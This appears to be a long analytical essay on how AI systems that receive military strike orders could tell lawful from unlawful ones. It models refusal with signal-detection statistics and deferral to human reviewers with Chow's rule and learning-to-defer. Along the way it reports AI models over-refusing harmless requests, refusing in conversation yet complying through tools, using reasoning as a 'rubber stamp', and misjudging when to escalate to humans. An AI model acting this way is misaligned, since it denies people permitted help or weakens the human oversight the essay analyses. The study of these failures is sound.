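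The calculations of d′ and c use 850 civilian requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe. A judge model was given only the replies and sorted each into one of six types. Only outright refusals counted as refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth report each effect size as a partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| What varied | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
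|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The models differed greatly in both discrimination (d′) and threshold (c), but the prompts mainly moved the threshold. Prompts to refuse gave the lowest average c, 0.302, and prompts to answer gave the highest, 0.553. The difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Making the prompts clearer lowered c from 0.506 to 0.435 and then to 0.363, but d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

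At these values of c, a model with a d′ of 2.36 would refuse about 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the prompts to refuse, compared with about 73% and 4% under the prompts to answer. For the 10,000 orders in the example, switching from "answer" to "refuse" would add about 8 correct refusals and 270 wrongful ones. If a wrongful compliance is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the switch would do more harm than good. The best c for this model would then be about 0.68, which is more permissive than the average for any prompt family, and prompts, though easy to change, are an imprecise way to reach it.

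Clarification prompts also raised the share of replies that asked for more information from 32.3% to 47.4%, whereas prompts to refuse raised refusals only from 15.5% to 20.8%. Asking a question is a form of deferral, so instructions may increase deferrals more than refusals. But the figures don't show whether the models asked about the right requests, and clearer prompts had little effect on how often they asked. The average d′ was lower under clarification prompts (2.28) than under prompts to answer (2.46), possibly because a model that responded to an unsafe request with a question got no credit for a refusal.

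The evidence is weakest for the most capable models. Ten open-weight models received all 850 requests, but GPT-6-Astra, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro received only 28 to 30 each because of the cost. The 28 requests that all 13 models shared include only eight unsafe ones, so one different reply to an unsafe request changes the correct-refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini-3.1-Pro's d′ of 4.08, the highest, is therefore very uncertain. The main result does not depend on these three models, because among the other ten, prompt family had a larger effect on c (0.360) than on d′ (0.063).

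Other limits apply to every model. A person who checked 105 of the judge's labels agreed with 68.6% of them, and most of the disagreements concerned safe partial help. Of the 600 unsafe requests, 400 come from a test set with no safe counterparts, so blatant wording may have inflated d′. Models could also respond differently to military orders than to civilian requests, which a team can test by running its own matched pairs under several prompts.

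Changing the model affected discrimination much more than any prompt did. Among the ten open-weight models, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. If each model's threshold were set to refuse 2.3% of lawful orders, the worst model would refuse about 15 of the 100 unlawful orders and the best about 85.

### Other causes of a moved threshold

Irrelevant input can also move the threshold. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports that attaching a blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. In all 14 settings where refusals of harmless and harmful requests both clearly changed, both rose or both fell. A machine that will receive camera images with its orders should therefore be tested with them, since its threshold may be different without them.

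Giving a model tools seems to raise its threshold for refusing, which may explain why some models refuse a request in text and then carry it out. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight open models responded to harmful requests in conversation and through tools. All eight refused less often when using tools. Their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools a request had to register as far more harmful before the model refused. Teaching such a model more law would probably not solve this, because the model already distinguishes harmful requests and doesn't act on the distinction.

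FitzGerald and colleagues raised a military model's answer rate by stripping out its refusals, but a test of legitimate queries alone cannot show what happened to its correct refusals. Evidence from a civilian model suggests that such a change can reduce them. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that a single adjustment across all tasks reduced correct refusals more than wrongful ones, because the correct refusals shared a common internal pattern while the patterns behind wrongful refusals differed from task to task.

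If models differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two error rates (r = −0.032). Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.16% of harmful ones. For Airavata-7B, the rates were 40.70% and 11.70%. A different threshold alone couldn't explain both increases. These figures can't be converted to d′, because a model could give a safe reply to a harmful prompt without refusing it, but they show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of good discrimination.

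### What better discrimination is worth

If the machine in the example refuses 2.3% of lawful orders, raising its d′ from 2 to 3 without changing that rate increases correct refusals from 50 to 84 of the 100 unlawful orders.

Raising d′ from 2 to 3 lowers the cost further than any threshold adjustment can at d′ = 2. With W = 20 and R = 1, the lowest possible cost at d′ = 2 is about 1,197. At d′ = 3, the best threshold is about 2.03, where the machine makes 83 correct refusals and 208 wrongful ones, for a total cost of about 542.

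### Legal judgement in simulated battles

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed military evidence on legal discrimination. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and facilities with both civilian and military uses. Each model played a commander and wrote a plan of action, which three judge models scored against checklists written by experts in military law.

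The compliance score is the share of legal decision points at which the plan complied with the law. The identification rate is the share of relevant legal constraints that the model mentioned. The refusal rate is the share of scenarios for which the model declined to produce a plan.

| Model | Refusal rate | Compliance score | Identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
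| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

Li and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that refusal is completely decoupled from legal compliance. The correlation between the two is about 0.7, largely because the three small models rarely refused and often broke the law. There is better evidence in which scenarios were refused, which seems to have depended on the topic rather than on legal judgement. All three closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused those set in post-Soviet Eurasia, which involved similar violence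 and dilemmas.

Compliance closely followed identification of legal constraints, and Li and colleagues infer that most violations happened because the model failed to notice that a constraint applied. If so, the main problem was poor discrimination, and lowering the threshold for refusal would have prevented violations only by causing many more refusals of lawful orders. The benchmark can't provide a d′, however, because the models planned operations and did not receive separate lawful and unlawful orders. Refusing a whole scenario is neither a correct nor a wrongful refusal of an order.

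Compressing a model to fit on small hardware can greatly weaken its legal judgement. When Li and colleagues stored the three small models' weights in 4 bits instead of 16, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the other two lost more than half of theirs. A team should therefore measure d′ on the compressed version that will run on the drone. A newer small model might start from a much higher score, since Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3 Mini date from 2024, but it would still need testing after compression.

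### Facts about the target and the authority

A fact improves discrimination if it tends to differ between lawful and unlawful orders. The number of facts the machine needs depends on the target. Drinkall distinguishes strikes on purely civilian targets, which appear to break the law outright, from strikes on dual-use infrastructure, whose legality depends on proportionality and precautions. A reliable report that a building is a school in normal use is almost enough to justify a refusal. If a bridge is reported to carry both ambulances and ammunition, the machine would also need information about how many civilians use it, what the army would gain by destroying it and whether the army could attack when it was empty.

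Facts about authority help less directly, because an order given without authority can still comply with the law of war. But lack of authority can be evidence that nobody checked the order properly. Suppose 90% of lawful strike orders and 60% of unlawful ones arrive with a record of legal review (these figures are invented). A missing record is then four times as likely for an unlawful order (40% against 10%), a likelihood ratio of 4. On its own, it would raise the probability of unlawfulness from 1% to about 3.9%, still below the 4.8% at which the machine should refuse when W = 20 and R = 1. It could, however, lead the machine to refuse an order that already looked doubtful.

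A machine can have the relevant facts and still fail to connect them. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models responded safely to an average of at least 95% of harmful requests that appeared word for word in a long text, but did much worse when they had to piece the same requests together from scattered fragments. An order to shell a grid reference poses a similar problem if a different message reports that a clinic has moved there. Engineers could make the connection easier to spot by having ordinary software look up everything known about the location and place it beside the order.

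Adding text indiscriminately may only move the threshold. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), a study of a civilian assistant for a device that records brain waves, found that the fullest context gave the highest accuracy but not the highest rate of safe responses. One possible explanation it suggests is that extra warnings can make a model refuse too much and irrelevant cases can distract it, but there are others, including random variation. Still, a team that adds ten pages of rules to every order should check whether the machine has become better at telling orders apart or just more likely to refuse.

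Wrong information can harm a model's planning more than missing information. Li and colleagues removed or contradicted parts of their scenarios and scored the models' plans from 0 to 1 for choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.48 with 40% contradicted. The models tended to pick one of two conflicting reports and ignore the other. When information about civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, they often compared only the troop numbers. These scores measure tactics, not legal judgement, but a machine that treats missing information about civilians as evidence that none are present would probably also carry out unlawful orders.

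### Explicit reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it decides seems to help, although the gains are often modest. Li and colleagues ran five of their models with and without a reasoning mode. With reasoning, compliance scores rose by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, with an average of 3.8. Reasoning removed 26% to 31% of violations for the four large models, but only about 6% for Qwen3.5-4B, which still complied at only 42.4% of decision points. The reasoning texts suggest that it helped because models that wrote out their steps checked more often whether a site was protected before recommending a strike.

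Greater caution alone could explain the higher compliance. Tactical scores also rose slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03, which is some evidence against this, because a model that avoided every risky attack would probably have planned worse battles. But the results don't include a separate wrongful-refusal rate, so they can't rule it out.

*A Blank Image* reports civilian refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, and its results show why a team needs both. It tested five models with reasoning switched off and on. Without any image, reasoning raised d′ in all five, by 0.20 to 0.38, and also raised the threshold, c. InternVL3.5-8B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 95.4% to 76.8% with reasoning on, so a team that looked only at those requests would conclude that reasoning had made the model less safe. But its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 31.5% to 3.5%, and its d′ rose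 from 2.16 to 2.54. If engineers could lower the threshold until the model again refused 31.5% of harmless requests, it should refuse about 98% of harmful ones, more than it did without reasoning.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model's reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for an answer it would have given anyway. They gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models seldom explored a harmful interpretation in their reasoning. When they did, their final answers tended to become harmful too. This is limited evidence, because a model has little reason to explore alternatives when a prompt is plainly harmful. The prompts that matter here are ambiguous, such as an order to fire on people running towards a bunker. To reason usefully about that order, a model would work out which facts would make it lawful or unlawful,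 and then look for them.

Checklists are a more structured form of reasoning, and they provide the best military example of two error rates moving apart. Li and colleagues asked five models to judge whether 27 plans broke the law, with and without the experts' checklists. The published percentages imply that 13 plans were lawful and 14 were not.

| | Unlawful plans detected | Lawful plans wrongly condemned | Approximate d′ |
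|---|---|---|---|
| Without checklists | 63% | 20% | 1.2 |
| With checklists | 84% | 6% | 2.5 |

These are averages over the five models, and d′ is calculated from them. Both rates improved, so a moved threshold can't explain the result. But 27 plans is a very small sample, and the standard did not come from lawyers outside the project. The models may partly have learned from the checklists what these particular experts looked for. A field version would also depend on whether the machine could answer the checklist's questions, such as how many civilians were in the building.

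Reasoning also takes time. The three small models averaged 27 to 31 seconds per decision on a laptop at full precision, even without a reasoning mode. If the platoon needs an answer in five seconds, engineers could keep a short checklist for urgent orders and use longer reasoning for strikes that can wait.

### Specialised training

Safety training often teaches models to refuse with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, suspected that this phrase leads models to associate refusal with alarming words. They trained four models on versions of the same 256 safety examples, mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. Some versions contained both the stock phrase and the reasons for refusing, and others only the reasons. One version also gave specific reasons, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior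 is illegal".

Llama-3.1-8B refused about 60% of harmless but alarming requests after training with the phrase, 35% after training with reasons alone, and 25% after training with specific reasons. It complied with 2% of harmful requests after training with the phrase and 4% to 5% after training with specific reasons. These rates imply that specific reasons raised d′ from about 1.8 to 2.3–2.4 and c from about −1.2 to −0.5. Training with specific reasons therefore improved discrimination and also raised the threshold. An engineer who wanted to keep harmful compliance at 2% could lower the threshold, which would bring back some of the wrongful refusals.

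This suggests training a refusing machine on matched orders, with reasons that name the decisive fact. The reason for refusing the unlawful hospital order would be that the patients are still inside and the mortar crew has gone. If the machine were trained on a refusal without a reason, it could learn to refuse orders because they contain the word "hospital".

Training on reasons can also start earlier. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had base models write structured notes on about 185,000 safe and unsafe prompts, covering the user's goal, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences of answering. They then trained the models on the accepted notes and the answers that followed from them. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, while the average score on general tests rose from 70.3 to 77.1. Most of the safety gain survived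 later training on general data alone. But the general tests cover subjects such as mathematics and science, where even an overcautious model has little reason to refuse, so they don't measure wrongful refusals. Better discrimination is therefore the more likely explanation, but these results don't rule out a moved threshold.

Further training can also lower discrimination. DeepSeek made one of its reasoning models by retraining Llama-3.3-70B on the outputs of a larger model. In tests by Gupta and Tanwisuth, the original Llama had a d′ of 2.29 and the retrained version 0.98. A team that teaches a model tactics or equipment maintenance should therefore remeasure both error rates afterwards, even if the training had nothing to do with refusals.

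### Combining checks

Two imperfect checks can discriminate better than either alone. One might examine the camera image while another compares the target's coordinates with a list of protected sites. Suppose each check gives every order a score, with a mean of 0 for lawful orders, a mean of 2 for unlawful ones and a standard deviation of 1. When the machine adds the two scores, the distance between the means doubles to 4. The random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum grows more slowly. If the errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the sum is 2 + 2r, and

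combined d′ = 4/√(2 + 2r)

If two checks each have a d′ of 2 and their errors are independent (r = 0), their combined d′ is 2.83. It is 2.31 if their errors correlate at 0.5, and it stays at 2 if they always make the same errors. With wrongful refusals held at 2.3%, the machine would correctly refuse about 80%, 62% and 50% of the orders it should refuse, respectively.

| | d′ | Correct refusals (of 100) |
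|---|---|---|
| One check | 2 | 50 |
| Two checks, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.31 | 62 |
| Two independent checks | 2.83 | 80 |

Correlation also limits how much adding checks can help. For n checks that each have a d′ of 2, the combined d′ is 2√(n/(1 + (n − 1)r)). When r = 0.5, this rises towards 2.83 as n grows but never reaches it, so a thousand such checks would do no better than two independent ones.

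Adding a weaker check may not improve discrimination. If the first check has d′ = 2 and the second has d′ = 1, combining them with the best weights raises d′ to 2.24 when their errors are independent. When their errors correlate at 0.5, no weighting raises d′ above 2, and simply adding the two scores lowers it to 1.73 because the weaker check contributes more noise than information.

How the machine combines its checks also affects discrimination. Grimal and Pollard's proposal, in which an order must pass every check, uses only a pass or fail result from each. With two independent checks at a threshold of 2, refusing any order that fails either one would produce 75 correct refusals and 445 wrongful ones. Adding the scores would produce 87 correct refusals for the same 445 wrongful ones, because the sum catches orders that look fairly bad on both checks but not bad enough to fail either.

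Independent errors are hard to get. Two language models that read the same description of a blurred image will both go wrong if the description is wrong, and models trained on similar text may share the same misunderstandings of the law. Running one model several times gives even less protection. Gupta and Tanwisuth had their judge model label each reply three times under differently worded instructions, and they warn that the three versions may share systematic errors. A camera and a radio receiver that detects an airliner's identification signal are more likely to fail independently, although a commander can still defeat both by supplying them with false information.

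A team can estimate r from its labelled test orders, but it must calculate the correlation separately for lawful and unlawful orders. Both scores tend to be higher for unlawful orders, so pooling the two groups makes the checks look more alike than they are. In a test with equal numbers of each, two independent checks, each with d′ = 2, would appear to correlate at 0.5.

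## Adding deferral to a human as a third output

A human reviewer can also act as a second check on the machine. Having a person judge all 10,000 orders would be slow and expensive, but the machine can defer only the doubtful ones. It then needs two thresholds instead of one. It complies with orders below the lower threshold, refuses those above the upper one and defers those in between.

### Chow's rule

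The idea goes back to early machines for reading printed characters, which C. K. Chow studied in 1957. In 1970 he published the general result now known as Chow's rule, under which a classifier withholds its answer when its best guess is too likely to be wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a withheld answer has a loss of c, the classifier should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answer "no" when it is below c, and otherwise withhold an answer. With c = 0.2, it withholds an answer when the probability of "yes" is between 20% and 80%. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, notes that this gives the fewest errors for any given share of withheld answers, provided the classifier's probabilities are exact.

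With military orders the two errors have different costs, so the limits are no longer symmetrical. Let D be the cost of deferring an order, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. As before, complying has an expected cost of qW and refusing one of (1 − q)R, where q is the probability that the order is unlawful. Deferring is cheaper than complying when q is above D/W, and cheaper than refusing when q is below 1 − D/R. The deferral band is therefore

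D/W < q < 1 − D/R

With W = 20, R = 1 and an invented D of 0.1, the band runs from 0.5% to 90%. It starts so low because the loss from a review (D) is only 1/200 of the loss from a wrongful compliance (W). If W and R were both 1, the limits would be D and 1 − D, as in Chow's rule.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula to decide when an expert should check a prediction about the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. It assigns a loss of 100 to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should defer whenever the probability of dangerous warmth is between 1% and about 67%.

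Sometimes deferral isn't worthwhile at any confidence score. Tortorella tested a diabetes classifier with the cost of withholding an answer fixed at 12.5. When a missed case cost 50 and a false alarm 25, withholding was never worthwhile. When both error costs doubled, it became worthwhile for scores between 0.20 and 0.25, and when they were eight times their original values, for scores between 0.10 and 0.90.

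### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every withheld answer, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Learning to defer, a newer branch of machine learning, also counts the mistakes of the person who takes over. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) define the system's loss as the machine's loss on the cases it decides plus the expert's loss on the rest. When all errors are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty of its own, the machine should defer if the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about that case.

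The same reasoning gives the band for a fallible reviewer. Suppose the reviewer passes a share m of the unlawful orders they see and blocks a share f of the lawful ones. Deferring then costs

D + qmW + (1 − q)fR

Setting this equal to the expected loss from complying, qW, and solving for q gives the lower limit. Setting it equal to the expected loss from refusing, (1 − q)R, gives the upper limit.

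lower limit = (D + fR) / ((1 − m)W + fR)

upper limit = ((1 − f)R − D) / (mW + (1 − f)R)

For a reviewer who passes 20% of unlawful orders and blocks 5% of lawful ones (also invented figures), the lower limit is 0.15/16.05, or about 0.9%, and the upper limit is 0.85/4.95, or about 17%.

The upper limit falls from 90% to 17% because the loss from a reviewer's miss is so large. Consider an order with an even chance of being unlawful. Refusing it has an expected loss of 0.5. If the machine defers it, there is a 10% chance that the order is unlawful and the reviewer passes it, and this alone has an expected loss of 2. The machine should therefore refuse without asking, even though the order's status is so uncertain. An army might still insist on human review for reasons of responsibility, but the expected loss would be higher.

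Doctors have used a similar pair of limits since Pauker and Kassirer derived them in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the lower limit, treats without testing if it is above the upper limit, and otherwise tests and acts on the result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports limits estimated from the choices of clinicians in South Africa. Their choices implied that, if no test was available, they would treat an unstable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis when the probability of tuberculosis was above 3.4%. With a rapid test available, the implied range for testing was 0.08% to 23%.

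De Rooij and colleagues leave the cost of the test itself out of their formulas, and they warn that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile even inside the range. For orders, the cost of review makes a large difference. In the table, the reviewer stays the same and only D changes.

| Cost of deferral (D) | Deferral band | Orders deferred (of 10,000) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% to 19% | 3,380 | 592 |
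| 0.1 | 0.9% to 17% | 1,649 | 823 |
| 0.3 | 2.2% to 13% | 750 | 1,045 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% to 9% | 375 | 1,154 |
| 0.71 | closed | 0 | 1,197 |

As D rises, the limits converge on R/(R + W), or 4.8%, the old boundary between complying and refusing. At that probability, complying and refusing both cost RW/(R + W), or about 0.95, and deferring costs D plus a share m + f of the same amount. The band is therefore open only when

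D < (1 − m − f) × RW/(R + W)

The first factor is the reviewer's Youden's J, the share of unlawful orders they block minus the share of lawful orders they block. Here it is 0.75, so the band closes when D reaches about 0.71. A reviewer who approves everything, blocks everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0, so the band never opens, however small D is.

### Ten thousand orders with a reviewer

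With D = 0.1, the limits of 0.9% and 17% correspond to evidence values of about 0.97 and 2.51. Of the 9,900 lawful orders, the machine carries out 8,246, defers 1,594 and refuses 60. Of the 100 unlawful orders, it carries out 15, defers 54 and refuses 30 (these sum to 99 because of rounding). The reviewer passes 11 of the 54 deferred unlawful orders and blocks about 80 of the 1,594 deferred lawful ones. This leaves 26 wrongful compliances and 139 wrongful refusals. The loss is 519 from wrongful compliances, 139 from wrongful refusals and 165 from reviews, or 823 in total.

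| Who decides | Orders deferred | Wrongful compliances | Wrongful refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 42 | 356 | 1,197 |
| Machine and fallible reviewer | 1,649 | 26 | 139 | 823 |
| The same, with the band for a perfect reviewer | 2,640 | 27 | 128 | 930 |
| Machine and perfect reviewer | 2,640 | 9 | 0 | 441 |
| Fallible reviewer alone | 10,000 | 20 | 495 | 1,895 |

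Deferral reduces both errors at once, which moving a single threshold can't do. The machine's discrimination stays at d′ = 2. The improvement comes from the reviewer, whose error rates imply a d′ of about 2.5, and from using the reviewer only for uncertain cases. A reviewer who judged every order would wrongly block 495 lawful ones, most of which the machine would have carried out without deferring.

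The third row shows what happens if engineers assume that the reviewer is perfect. The machine defers nearly 1,000 more orders, which leads to one more wrongful compliance and 11 fewer wrongful refusals. The extra wrongful compliance occurs because the reviewer lets through some orders that the machine should have refused without deferring.

A team that has already fixed its deferral band can calculate the highest review cost, D, at which deferral still lowers the total cost. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, divide the error costs that deferral saves by the number of deferred cases. For the band from 0.9% to 17%, the saving is about 539 over 1,649 orders, or 0.33 each. If D rose above 0.33 and the team kept this band, it would do better with no reviewer, but if it narrowed the band as D rose, deferral would keep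 reducing the total cost until D reached 0.71.

### Whether the reviewer's errors are independent

These calculations assume that the reviewer's errors do not depend on the machine's evidence. The reviewer passes 20% of unlawful orders, whether the machine's evidence that they are unlawful is strong or weak. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) makes the same assumption about a small language model that hands difficult tasks to a larger one. It assumes that the larger model's chance of success is unrelated to the signs that the small model is struggling.

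This assumption is probably too generous for orders. An unlawful order that the machine scores as only slightly suspicious may also seem only slightly suspicious to a person, especially if both rely on the same blurred video. The 30 unlawful orders that the machine refuses outright are likely to be the easy ones, so a reviewer who would pass 20% of all unlawful orders may pass a much larger share of those the machine defers. If the reviewer passed 40% of the unlawful orders in the band, the total cost would rise from 823 to 1,041. Above about 54%, the total cost would be higher with this band than with no reviewer. The team should therefore measure the reviewer's error rates on test orders that the machine defers.

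Independence is more plausible if the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, such as radio reports from a patrol near the target. Mozannar and Sontag's model allows the expert to have such information.

The reviewer may also change their standards from one order to the next. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that two-threshold models recommend too little testing because they treat a test's error rates as fixed. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose the reviewer likewise sees the machine's probability and sets the threshold that minimizes expected loss for each order, and that the reviewer's own evidence follows two bell curves with a d′ of 2.5. The deferral band would then run from about 0.9% to 65%, rather than ending at 17%. Near the top of that band, the reviewer would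 block more than half of the lawful orders but pass fewer than 1% of the unlawful ones.

### Learning the reviewer's strengths

Learning to defer replaces the fixed rates m and f with estimates for each case. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra answer that a neural network can give. For each training example, the network is rewarded for the correct label, and also for deferring if the expert was right. The machine can then specialise in what the expert does badly. They illustrate this with two groups of cases that a simple model cannot handle together. A model trained alone would still try to fit both, but if the expert is perfect on the larger group, the model should ignore that group and learn the smaller one. A machine whose reviewers were good at recognising hospitals but poor at telling ambulances from troop carriers could likewise concentrate on vehicles.

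The method needs records of what reviewers decided on orders whose correct labels are known. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that earlier methods required every expert's opinion on every training case, ignored that some errors cost more than others, and assumed unlimited reviewers. Their method needs only one expert's opinion per case. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine artificial analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives.

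A reviewer's reliability can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. If f rose similarly from 17% to 28% and everything else in the example stayed the same, the deferral band would shrink from 1.7%–15% to 2.3%–13%. Mou and colleagues feed the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers into the deferral rule, so that the machine defers less when the expert is doing badly. In tests with simulated experts, this method outperformed standard learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. An army would find it harder to apply because it may take weeks to establish whether a reviewer was right about a strike.

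Feedback is also one-sided, because a review can correct the machine only if the machine defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a language model that wrongly rates itself reliable on some kind of question stops deferring those questions, and so never receives the answers that would correct it. The paper's algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises only as expert answers come in. The threshold also depends on how many cases are already waiting. In the terms used here, a longer queue raises D and narrows the band.

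### Calibration

A machine with a single threshold can work without probabilities, because engineers can adjust the threshold until the error rates look right. Deferral makes this harder, since two thresholds have to be right at once and one of them is close to zero. The machine's probabilities therefore have to be well calibrated, especially near the lower threshold.

Small errors in the machine's probabilities are tolerable. If it reports half the true odds that each order is unlawful, the total cost in the example rises from 823 to 879. If it reports a tenth of the true odds, it carries out 55 of the 100 unlawful orders without asking anyone, and the cost rises to 1,286, which is higher than with a well-calibrated machine and no reviewer. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The degree of miscalibration in a deferral policy's probabilities limits its excess cost, and the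 worst cases are those where the model is confidently wrong.

Better discrimination does not make up for poor calibration. Yu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the risk of error from six groups of signals. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.889 compared with 0.869. But using it led to a higher loss, 0.567 per day compared with 0.416, and sent 44% of days for review instead of 31%. Under the losses they assigned, a "safe" prediction needs review if its risk of error is above 1%, and the model had to learn to estimate such small risks from 1,195 examples, of which about 8% were errors. An army would have even fewer real unlawful orders to learn from.

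*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. A team could similarly choose the two thresholds directly, by finding the pair that gives the lowest total loss on labelled orders. The team would need to weight those orders to match the base rate in service.

Orders unlike anything in the calibration data are a harder problem, because the machine's probabilities for them may mean nothing. Yu and colleagues' system assigns at least a 50% risk of error to any such case, which in their setting usually sends it to the reviewer. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, it flagged every case. Under the same rule, the machine in the example would refuse every order when it first arrived in a new theatre of war, because a 50% probability of unlawfulness is well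 above the upper limit of 17%. Its designers would have to decide separately whether unfamiliar orders should go to a human.

Language models are unreliable at deciding for themselves when to defer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Each model was told how accurate a prediction was likely to be and could act on it or escalate to a human. GPT-5-mini escalated more than half the time only when accuracy fell below about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so below 91%. When the models had to judge their own accuracy, they were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in all but one borderline case when it was told the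 accuracy. Without that information, its share of correct choices fell to about 84% because it made the figures up. This is another reason to have ordinary software compare a tested probability with the limits of the band.

### Whether models can predict their own refusals

A model's confidence about its own behaviour could be used to decide when it should defer. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Tanay Gondil tested how well models predict their own refusals, using 300 requests that ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful, each in three wordings. He asked four models whether they would refuse each request and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. He then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation and recorded whether they refused. A "hit" in this experiment is a refusal that the model predicted.

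| Model | d′ | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy at highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% |

The calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. Llama had the second-highest d′ but the worst calibration, and it was less accurate when most confident than overall. A system that sent only Llama's low-confidence predictions to a human would have missed many of its mistakes. The same system would have worked well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, since 85% of its predictions were at the highest confidence and 98.3% of those were right. All four models did much worse on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which are the ones a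 deferral band should catch. Requests about weapons were among the hardest to predict.

This is only indirect evidence about unlawful orders, because the signal in the experiment is the model's own refusal. A model could refuse every lawful order and still predict its refusals perfectly. The finding that good discrimination and good calibration do not always occur together still applies, so a team has to measure both. Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, so counting how often a machine refuses the same order in repeated runs is unlikely to give the finely graded probability that a deferral band needs.

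### Questions, partial compliance and silent delay

Asking for clarification is the simplest of the other responses to a doubtful order that look like deferral. The machine still has to decide once it has the answer, whereas in a deferral the reviewer decides. The question also usually goes to the person who gave the order, who may be mistaken or lying. Suppose the machine puts the probability that an order is unlawful at 10% and asks whether the building is empty. It could comply without a review if the answer brought that probability below 0.9%, but for that a "yes" would have to be about 12 times as likely for a lawful order as for an unlawful one. An officer's word is seldom such strong evidence, but a fresh image of the building might be.

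Gathering more evidence can be better than deferring to a human at once. Shaikh shows that a model partway through a task may be right to continue even when deferring seems slightly better, because the next piece of evidence could make the right choice clear. A drone with fuel to spare, for example, could circle once more for another look before calling a human reviewer.

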